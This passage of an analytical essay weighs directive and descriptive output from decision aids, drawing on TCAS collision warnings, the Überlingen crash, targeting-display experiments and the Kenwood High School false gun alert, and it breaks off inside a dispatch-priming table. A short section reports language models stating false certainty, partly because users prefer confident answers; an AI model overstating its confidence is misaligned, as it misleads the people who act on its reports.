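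*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots in a simulated targeting task and varied how much the computer did. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The results favoured leaving the final release to the pilot, which is also how a descriptive aid divides the work. The study does not show whether pilots who controlled the release would decide better after reading "enemy vehicle" or "release now".

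A deadline of a second or two could make the advantage of descriptions larger or smaller than it was in these experiments. The officer might obey a wrong command without looking at the man's hand, which would make commands even more dangerous than they were in the simulators. Or the officer might have no time to check a description either, and fire as readily in response to "possible handgun" as to "fire". Descriptions would then lose most of their advantage.

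## When commands work: aviation warnings and orders to hold fire

Since the 1990s, airline pilots have taken spoken commands from a collision warning system when they have under a minute to act and hundreds of lives are at stake. This system is the strongest case for directive output because its commands give pilots something a description could not.

### From "traffic" to "climb"

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. Each aircraft's unit sends out radio signals, and other aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance.

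The first warning is descriptive. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and an amber circle marks the other aircraft on a display. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, this traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, depending on the system's sensitivity setting. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response. They look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command, the resolution advisory, which comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point.

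*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software chooses the command. The software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then compares several manoeuvres in that direction and selects the mildest one that leaves enough distance, for instance 400 feet. If the other aircraft's track is too uncertain, it gives no command. Designers have also switched commands off at low altitude, according to *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft.

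When both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". A command works better than a description here because two crews who each learned only that an aircraft was approaching at their own height might both decide to descend. Neither crew can see what the other is about to do, and they have no time to discuss it.

Air traffic controllers take no part in this exchange, so their instructions can undo it. Pilots must therefore obey TCAS immediately, even when a controller tells them otherwise, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice from the Swiss regulator BAZL. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

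TCAS appears to work. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cut the risk of collision about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft carried it. *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other at the same altitude near the Canary Islands when TCAS sounded in both cockpits. The Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400, and both continued safely.

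### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
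|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | – | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller it is descending | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" |

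In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had received TCAS training, but none of the crew had practised in simulator sessions that reproduce a whole flight, as the Boeing's pilots regularly had.

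The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. Obeying the wrong command was worse than obeying neither. An aid that issues commands in a police or army unit likewise adds a second source of orders. If a sergeant shouts "wait" while a headset displays "fire", everyone needs to know beforehand which has priority.

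### How often pilots obey

The rule has been clear since Überlingen, but pilots still often fail to follow it properly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar records from nine million flight hours in Europe for *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used two methods to judge each response eight seconds after the command.

By the strict method, pilots followed 38% of commands and flew the opposite way in 34%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the 34% figure may be too high, because an aircraft climbing fast when it gets a TCAS command to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later. By their more lenient method, which allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction, pilots followed 55% of commands, went the right way but too slowly in 31%, and flew the opposite way in only 1%. Pilots did worst on commands to climb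 or descend, correctly following about a quarter of them by the strict method and just under a third by the lenient one.

Radar data cannot show why some pilots do not follow commands. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that about 15% of the pilots who had received a command had taken part in an event where the crew did not follow one. The main reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The survey also found that crews were less likely to disregard commands if they had regular simulator training with realistic scenarios and no advance warning.

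The wording of a command matters too. According to an FAA booklet, a TCAS update replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" to make clear that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent. Airbus has gone further with a function that uses the autopilot and the pilot's steering display to help crews follow commands. Such automation is a natural next step once designers want people to obey every time, and it leaves the person with less to do. The need for it also weakens the claim that a command guarantees fast action, since trained pilots with at least 15 seconds often respond too slowly.

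### "Pull up"

Ground-proximity warning systems have a simpler task, because terrain doesn't move and the right direction is almost always up. The equipment compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map, and if a crash is close, it issues the command "pull up".

These commands are reliable only when the terrain map and the aircraft's position are accurate. IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* lists out-of-date terrain databases as a safety issue and describes growing interference with satellite navigation. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground or water still accounted for 16% of fatal commercial accidents from 2016 to 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many crews ignored a warning or how many crashes the warnings prevented.

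### Would a command to fire meet the same conditions?

TCAS seldom orders a manoeuvre that makes things worse, but nearly all its commands are unnecessary. Michalski and Drozdowski counted 1,256 initial commands in the nine million flight hours they studied. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners worldwide currently have about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, or 0.014 collisions in nine million. Even if the risk without TCAS were a hundred times higher, the commands would have prevented 1.4 collisions, or about one for every 900 commands. This estimate is rough because it combines European and worldwide figures.

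A false alarm rate like that is acceptable only because a needless climb does so little harm. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, the threshold formula justifies a command whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.01%. If an aid's "fire" commands had the same false alarm rate as TCAS, officers who followed them would shoot about 900 harmless people for each attacker they stopped.

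The most important condition is therefore that a wrong response does little harm. A pilot who climbs needlessly can descend again, and TCAS can reverse a command that isn't working. A command to fire doesn't meet this condition at all, because an officer can't take back a shot.

The second condition is that someone has measured how well the commands work. Aircraft report their altitude, and physics limits how they move, so engineers can simulate an encounter many times with and without a command. They can also check real encounters against radar and flight recorders. A man reaching into his jacket sends no such data, and he may be trying to deceive the officer. If the officer kills him, investigators may find out whether he had a gun, but nobody can observe whether he would have attacked, so they can't fully check whether a command to fire was correct.

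TCAS also selects from a few vertical manoeuvres, which its designers kept simple so that pilots could perform them under stress. The command "Fire" is just as simple to carry out, but the aid would first have to compare firing with taking cover, shouting or waiting.

A command to the officer also lacks the main advantage of a TCAS command, which is coordination with the other party. The suspect has no device telling him to drop the phone when the officer's headset displays a command. Devices worn by several officers could coordinate with each other, for example to keep one officer out of another's line of fire, but that is a reason to tell an officer not to shoot.

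Police forces and armies could fairly easily meet the last condition, that users be drilled. But drilling alone would make matters worse, because it makes people obey faster, and fast obedience is valuable only if the other conditions hold. Pilots also have more time. TCAS allows them five seconds just to react, more than twice as long as a close-range shooting may last.

Officers also learn more than pilots do from looking. A pilot who sees another aircraft's lights at night still can't tell which way its crew is about to turn. An officer can see an open hand, but a rule of immediate obedience would make the officer ignore it.

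Defence against ballistic missiles comes closer to meeting the conditions, because radar can track the threat and the crew has few options. But the machine can also fire by itself, without ordering a person to.

### Commands only to hold fire

These failures mostly involve commands to shoot, which suggests a one-sided rule. An aid could order an operator to hold fire, or apply a label that discourages shooting, such as "friendly" or "protected site", but could never order or recommend shooting.

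Orders to hold fire are attractive because they require less certainty than orders to shoot. Under the threshold formula, if a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a wrongful failure to shoot, "fire" requires a probability above 90% that the person is a deadly threat, while "hold fire" requires only a probability above 10% that the person is not. A detector could therefore be reliable enough for hold-fire orders even if it is far too unreliable for orders to shoot. An officer who holds fire can also often still shoot a moment later.

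The advantage depends on how the two errors are weighted. If an army counted a soldier's death from wrongly holding fire as four times as bad as a wrongful killing, it would need to be 80% sure that a person was harmless before ordering "hold fire", but only 20% sure that the person was a threat before ordering "fire". The one-sided rule is therefore partly a moral choice to put the burden of proof on killing, and its supporters should defend it as a moral choice.

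A restraining message can also give the operator information they lack, as TCAS does. A soldier can't see a friendly unit's radio beacon through a wall, or recognise from the air that a plain building is a clinic. Devices that report only "friend" or "unknown" supply this kind of information. "Friendly" and "protected site" are descriptions rather than commands, because they name no action. They may be better than "hold fire" alone, since they give the operator a reason to check.

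TCAS offers weak evidence that people would obey a command to hold fire. By the lenient method, pilots correctly followed 62% to 69% of commands to level off, about twice the rate for commands to climb or descend. But TCAS usually gives this command to a crew that was about to level off anyway. "Hold fire" would matter most to an officer who had already decided to shoot, and that officer might override it, as the Vincennes crew did with a correct identification.

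#### When restraint kills

A wrong "hold fire" can kill the operator or the people the operator is protecting, because even a brief hesitation could be fatal in a two-second encounter. An attacker might carry a captured beacon. A school is a protected site, but a police officer may have to shoot a gunman inside one, and an aid that relied only on the map would still issue "hold fire".

Taken literally, the nine-to-one calculation would have an aid order an officer to hold fire against a man who was 89% likely to be a deadly threat. Few officers would wear such a device, and few police forces could defend it after a death. A restraint command should therefore require positive evidence that the person or place is protected, such as a verified beacon. A low gun score isn't enough, because the camera may have missed the gun.

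This narrower rule would prevent fewer mistaken shootings and would do little for the man with the phone, who has no beacon. It would also leave operators free to override the message, which they must be able to do when a beacon is in the wrong hands.

#### When silence sounds like permission

Operators who grow used to "hold fire" may come to treat its absence as approval to shoot. Suppose that of every 100 people approaching a military checkpoint, 10 are friendly soldiers with beacons, 85 are civilians and 5 are attackers. The aid recognises 8 of the soldiers and displays "friendly". It displays nothing for the other 92 people, who are 2 soldiers, 85 civilians and 5 attackers.

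When the aid is silent, the chance that a person is a friendly soldier falls from 10% to 2.2%, which is useful, but the chance that the person is an attacker rises only from 5% to 5.4%. Even if the aid recognised every friendly soldier, the chance of an attacker would rise only to 5.6%. A guard who reads silence as "enemy" would nearly always be wrong, and civilians would be harmed as a result. Better detection of friendly soldiers could even make this mistake more common by giving guards more reason to trust the aid.

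Silence can also mean that the aid isn't working. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 122,068 airline flights over 14 days and found 696 on which TCAS was set to give traffic advisories but no commands. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Other aircraft still appear on the display in that mode, so a crew may not notice that the commands are off. Similarly, a soldier whose beacon receiver had failed could see an ordinary picture with no "friendly" labels.

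Ending a restraint command is also difficult. TCAS ends its warning with "clear of conflict", and the pilot returns to the planned route. If "hold fire" disappeared from a headset while a soldier was aiming at someone, the soldier could easily take that as an order to shoot. A one-sided aid would need to display "unknown" when it has no identification, show separately whether its checks are running, and never announce that a target is clear.

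## Ways of showing uncertainty to someone with seconds to decide

A description can replace a command only if the operator has time to read it and act on it. People can take in a familiar shape or colour in under a second. They need longer to weigh a number against what they see. At least one display designed to show uncertainty seems to have made soldiers less cautious.

### Digits and shapes

Bruce Coury, who had compared status information with recommendations for identifying aircraft, also studied how deadlines affect the reading of displays. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to work out from four readings which of four states a system was in. Half saw the readings as digits, while the others saw a polygon whose shape depended on them. Each person then worked under three time limits based on how long they had needed in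 training.

| Time limit | Digits: seconds on screen / correct answers | Polygon: seconds on screen / correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time | 3.7 / 90% | 1.8 / 81% |
| Half the usual time | 1.8 / 88% | 0.9 / 80% |
| Shortest | 0.9 / 58% | 0.6 / 73% |

People did better with digits than with a polygon when they had enough time, but with about 0.9 seconds, those reading digits got 58% right and those looking at a polygon got 80%. Under the shortest limit, more than half the errors in both groups were failures to answer in time.

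The polygon performed worst when the readings lay near the border between two states. This is a serious weakness in a display meant to convey uncertainty, because operators most need to know about uncertainty in borderline cases. Coury and Boulette suggest showing both formats.

A single "70%" is much quicker to read than four readings, so the problem is smaller for one probability than the 58% figure would imply. But Coury's participants only had to name the state, not decide what to do about it.

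### What "possible" means

Words spare the officer the arithmetic, but they are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An officer who reads "possible handgun" could therefore think a handgun is unlikely or very likely.

People also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common. An officer at an armed robbery might think "possible handgun" means a higher chance of a gun than a school guard would. If the designer had already adjusted the score for the setting, the officer would be counting the base rate twice. A police force could reduce the confusion by fixing the meanings of two or three such expressions and drilling officers on them.

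*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people make more risk-averse decisions when they see uncertainty expressed as both a word and a number. In the paper's own experiment, people decide whether to switch off an electrical circuit, where the cautious choice is fairly clear. It is less clear in a lethal-force decision, because an officer who fears being shot might see firing as the cautious choice.

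If a display does include numbers, users should be able to see them without taking any action. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two ways of showing an aid's uncertainty about targets on a military map. Users understood the situation better when labels showed the probabilities than when seeing them required hovering over a dot. However, the test had few users, and the scenario paused while they answered questions.

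### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, is as quick to read as a coloured light but conveys some of the information in the detector's score. It has at least two cut-offs, where an ordinary alarm has one, so a gun detector might show amber for scores between 0.30 and 0.90 and red for anything higher.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on only four people, who did a tracking task while watching a row of numbers for a signal. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to their workload.

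Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey published a larger experiment in 2014. Sixty people did sums to order supplies for a simulated chemical plant, while an alarm system checked a new container every eight seconds. Half the participants had only a red alarm, and the other half also had an amber warning that the container was "possibly" faulty. Over 100 containers, the two-color system gave 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were correct. The red-only system gave a red alarm in all 68 cases. Some participants in each group could inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it.

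| Response | Ordinary alarm | Graded: amber | Graded: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when inspection was impossible | About two-thirds | 31% | 99% |
| Inspected first, when they could | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without inspecting, when they could inspect | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people couldn't inspect, those with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions. That difference disappeared when people could inspect, but those with graded alarms still got more of the sums right, because they spent less time on the alarms. So people can use a graded signal while busy, at least when they have eight seconds.

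They did so partly by not questioning red alarms. Two of the 16 red alarms were false, yet people who couldn't inspect acted on nearly all 16, and those who could inspect often didn't. That was reasonable in a game where a mistake lost them two points. If officers learned to shoot on red, the same habit would leave false alarms unchecked when the detector's confidence was highest. Graded alarms are safer if officers are drilled to respond to every colour with a reversible action, such as moving to cover and looking at the hand.

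### Boxes, glows and bars

A headset can also mark the suspected object in the officer's view, usually with a box, so the officer doesn't have to search for it. US Army researchers writing in DSIAC (2020), a defence journal, warn that boxes can draw attention away from threats the software missed. A mark that switches between "threat" and "no threat" may also flicker when someone keeps hiding and revealing a weapon.

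The article recommends a soft glow around each person that brightens as the probability of a threat rises. It advises against a separate percentage because a soldier would have to attend to both the target and the number, then connect them. A glow can also mislead, since a soldier might think a brighter one means a more dangerous person rather than a more certain identification. The article gives a similar example from weather maps, where people mistake a widening cone of possible hurricane paths for a growing storm.

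Tests on soldiers give these ideas little support so far. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), by Aaron Gardony's team at a US Army research centre, reports results from 40 soldiers in a virtual street. They had to decide from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether to shoot. The approaching soldier was marked with a box, a glow or nothing, and the marks carried no information about uncertainty. Neither mark clearly affected how often participants mistook friend for enemy or the reverse. With the box, they let the target come to 25 metres before deciding, compared with 27 or 28 metres with the glow or no mark, a delay of between half a second and a second at the target's walking speed.

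*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a later experiment that added time pressure. It recruited 36 soldiers and analysed results from 29. The soldiers saw a plain box, a box with a bar that filled as the estimated threat rose, or a box with a row of ten dots that filled in the same way. A points score and a small risk of being shot pushed them to decide quickly, and they took 3.3 seconds on average.

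The bar and dots did not reduce errors overall. When the uniforms were easy to tell apart and the target started close, soldiers with any of the displays were more careful about answering "enemy" than "friendly". When the target started farther away, soldiers still showed this caution with the plain box, but not with the bar or the dots.

| Clear uniform, distant start | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
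|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Box with bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box with dots | 33% | 37% |

A wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friendly soldier. These figures are uncertain. The ranges for the box and the dots overlap, and the published range for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar must be a misprint, because it doesn't include the reported 39%. The pattern is still worrying. The simulated aid became more accurate as the target approached, so soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least accurate. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the aid when the target was hard to see. A soldier may read a three-quarters-full bar as "enemy", even though the designer meant it to show doubt.

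### "Friend" or "unknown"

Armies have also tried rifle-mounted combat identification aids. These send out a signal and report "friend" if a transponder worn by a friendly soldier replies, and "unknown" if none does.

A soldier should interpret the same "unknown" display differently depending on how often the aid fails to recognise friends. Suppose a training exercise contains 50 friends and 50 enemies. If the aid recognises 45 of the friends, "unknown" covers 50 enemies and 5 friends, so 91% of the unknowns are enemies. If it recognises only 25 friends, 67% of the unknowns are enemies.

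Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested in 2009 whether people take an aid's reliability into account. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with aids of different reliability, and only half were told how reliable each aid was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others, who had to guess how strongly the word "unknown" pointed to an enemy.

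Soldiers can't easily recall a reliability figure under fire, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the figure on the display. They compared a pie chart with a mesh of randomly filled cells, and showed reliability either together with the target's identity or separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the two, and distinguished targets better with the mesh. When they saw still scenes only briefly, the mesh helped more than the pie chart only at the less reliable settings. These results support DSIAC's advice to build certainty into the mark itself.

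An identification aid does not have to slow the shooter down much. In a 2003 live-fire experiment reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their vision and fired rifles fitted with such an aid. The aid caused no practical increase in their average reaction time.

A camera aid could display "cannot tell" when its score is near the middle or the image is unlike its training data. It should distinguish "no weapon found" from "view blocked", because only the first is evidence about whether the person facing the officer is armed. The message also needs to be unobtrusive. A new alert saying "cannot tell" could pull the officer's eyes away from the person's hand, whereas an outline that stays grey would not.

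### Evidence on a warship's screen

A ship's crew tracking an aircraft may have time for more than a colour. After the 1988 Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its prototype decision aid drew on Klein's account of how experts recognise situations. As Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, describes it, the prototype had seven windows, including these:

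- **Track history** plotted an aircraft's altitude, speed and distance over the previous 12 minutes. The Vincennes crew had believed that the climbing airliner was descending, a mistake that such a graph would make easier to catch.
- **Comparison with norms** checked the aircraft's speed and altitude against the usual ranges for fighters, airliners, helicopters and other types. In one version, colours marked each feature as a good fit, uncertain or a poor fit.
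- **Intent** listed possible explanations of what the aircraft was doing. For each one, the window gave the supporting evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to accept.

The intent window shows assumptions that a single probability hides. For example, an officer who sees that "attack" depends on assuming the pilot heard a radio warning can question that assumption. But reading and comparing explanations takes time, so nothing similar would fit into a two-second encounter.

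The prototype recommended actions, although Rummel writes that it "does not make decisions of its own". One window helped officers use preplanned responses, and another listed the next planned action for each aircraft and when to take it. The prototype therefore combined descriptions with directive output, though the actions came from plans made before the encounter.

Rummel interviewed experienced tactical officers and ship's captains about the designs. The report charts the preferred screens of 11 of them. Eight wanted to see only the latest alert for each aircraft, with earlier alerts a click away. Seven preferred a simple grid of fits and misfits to a graph of speed against altitude. One, from a group Rummel calls "reluctant users", wanted neither of the windows that offered hypotheses.

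These opinions about a display don't establish that officers decide better with it. In 1996, Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins reported a performance test with eight teams of experienced naval officers. With the prototype, the teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, asked fewer questions to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. That is good evidence that officers can use organised evidence under pressure. But more defensive action against real threats would not have saved the airliner, so the test should also measure how often teams leave harmless aircraft alone.

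### Whether the number is right

All these displays depend on the model's confidence scores, which may be wrong even when the model ranks objects well. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were often overconfident, meaning their confidence scores were higher than the share of cases they got right.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a detector's confidence scores. For a yes-or-no detector, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, where engineers choose T using test cases with known answers. Suppose only 81 of every 100 objects with a raw score of 0.95 turn out to be guns. The raw odds are 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Setting T to 2 takes their square root, 4.36, which gives a probability of 4.36 / 5.36, or 0.81. Under the nine-to-one weighting, this correction moves the score from above the 0.90 threshold for shooting to below it.

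The correction holds only for conditions like those in the test cases. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse as new data become less like the training data. Gardony and colleagues note that target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that no training set fully covers. A score can also be right on average but wrong in each setting. If objects scored 0.70 are guns 90% of the time in daylight and 50% at night, and half the cases come from each, the score is correct overall but too low in daylight and too high at night.

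Language models add a further problem if a designer asks one to state its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it gave a number, usually 5, the top of the scale. People read numbers more consistently than words, but the model's numbers were much less reliable in this test. A number on an officer's display should therefore come from error rates measured in similar conditions, never from a model's stated confidence.

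User feedback may worsen overconfidence in language models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research suggesting that models sound confident partly because they are trained on human preferences, and users prefer answers that sound certain. The paper also argues that measuring calibration is not enough, because the danger depends on how people act on what they read.

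### When a number works like an order

A precise number can change how sure people feel without making them more accurate. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement tends to move towards the confidence an AI displays. An undecided officer who reads "90%" may feel fairly sure and mistake that feeling for independent evidence from the scene.

Showing uncertainty can also lower users' confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users planning hospital shifts felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, though their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Hesitation does little harm in shift planning but could get an officer killed, so supporters of commands can reasonably count the loss of confidence against probability displays.

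Rules can turn a number into an order. If a police force told officers they may shoot when the display reads at least 90%, "91%" would work like "fire" and "89%" like "hold fire", even though the two-point difference is probably smaller than the error in the score. An officer who held fire at 91% and lost a colleague would have to explain that choice to investigators who had the number on record. Removing the cut-off from the rules would reduce this pressure but leave the officer to work out what 91% means.

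For a two-second encounter, a display that marks the person's hand with a word such as "handgun?" is more promising than one that shows a probability, if officers have learned what the question mark means. A dispatcher or an air defence crew has more time to use a probability and can ask what it is based on.

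## Policing: from a camera alert to a drawn gun

A gun alert from a school camera usually passes through several people before it reaches an armed officer, and most of them have minutes to check it. On 20 October 2025, the people responsible for checking an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled it within about two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

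Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a lift home. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand on the camera footage. According to Matthews, the students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools.

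| Time | Who acted | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert | An alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department representative | A cancellation |
| 7:17 pm | The principal | A report of the alert, to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school) |
| After 7:17 pm | The resource officer | A call to the local police precinct |
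| 7:23 pm | The first officer to arrive | Nothing further; the officer was responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon" |

The principal did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on the state inspector general's findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came as a text message, which someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook.

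According to the complaint, which Simpson (2026) summarises in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon. As the officers left, one told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". Running from eight armed strangers would have been understandable, and officers expecting a gun could have taken it as a threat.

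### Findings, allegations and replies

According to the state inspector general, Allen's hand set off the alert, with something in it that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had earlier blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way he held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. These explanations largely overlap, and the investigators' findings about the people involved are more useful. The investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because they got no attendance logs. They also found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

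The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The number of recipients matters because each additional one might start a police response outside the district's procedure. Administrators received alerts only for awareness, and the district expected them to take any concern to its central security staff, who decide whether to notify the police. The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff, but also reported the alert to the resource officer.

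Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to police, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. It accuses the company of negligence and the police of unlawful stops and searches. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and a ban on such systems in the county until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, cancelling them and training staff. No court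 has ruled on these claims.

The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figures don't quite establish that. They imply that of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 passed review by Omnilert's staff and fewer than four justified a call to the police. But Matthews points out that some of the others were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The software was therefore not necessarily wrong about all of them.

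The police, the school district and Omnilert have each defended their part. The police department said its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The superintendent said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators, but declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert apologised to the students but defended its system, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). It argued that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that the quick cancellation is "exactly why human review matters".

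Omnilert is right about the district's reviewers, who caught the mistake, but its reply leaves out its own reviewers, who had looked at the same alert first and passed it on. The police statement has a different weakness. If the response was proportionate to the information provided, then the quality of that information determined how much danger the students were in.

### How a doubtful report becomes a certain one

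The phrase "suspicious person with a weapon" describes a situation but does not specify an action. Nobody in the official timeline told the police to draw their guns. But police commonly draw their weapons when approaching someone reported to be armed, so the description had the same effect as an instruction.

The description also left out facts that would have weakened it, including that a camera system had raised the alarm, that the image was ambiguous, and that three people had looked at it and seen no threat. Omitting the source probably did as much damage as omitting a probability would have. A witness who has watched a man wave a pistol is presumably right far more often than a school camera alert, and an officer who hears only "with a weapon" can't tell which one prompted the call. Retelling can even look like confirmation. At Kenwood, a principal, a resource officer and a precinct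 all appeared to confirm that there was a gun, but they were all relying on one image.

Body-camera footage shows officers looking at that image at the scene, where several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. WMAR-2 News reports that this happened after the search. One of the officers remarked, "AI is not the best," according to The Baltimore Banner. If they had studied the image on the way, they might have approached more slowly, though few officers would risk their lives on their reading of a crumpled object in a still photograph.

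People also leave out caveats when they relay information without AI. In November 2014, a man phoned the police in Cleveland, Ohio, about someone in a park who was pointing a gun at people. He said the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker passed on neither remark. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had been playing with an airsoft pistol.

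Officers also tend to adopt dispatchers' classifications. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes research by Gillooly on calls about mental health or assaults in public. Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to class such a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had already done so. Call-takers vary in how they apply subjective categories such as "emotionally disturbed person", so Gillooly suggests giving them more specific criteria.

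The students' lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures could have stopped the response at Kenwood, provided that the resource officer told the precinct where the report came from. The lawyers also propose requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That would not have helped by itself, because the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled.

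### "Appears to be holding a gun"

No one fired at Kenwood. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), Paul Taylor, a former police officer, measured how a short description affects the decision to shoot. He randomly assigned 306 active officers to different dispatch messages and put them in a firearms simulator. Inlander's *Study* reports that the officers came from 18 agencies.

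Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. Each officer stood alone in front of a blank screen with a laser pistol and heard about a possible trespasser, a man walking around a house and peering in at the windows. About a third heard nothing more. Of the rest, half received an update on the way that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and half that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone". The screen then showed a man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pockets. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out either a phone and pointed it as if to film, or a handgun and pointed it as if to shoot.

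| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot when he drew a phone | Officers who shot when he drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
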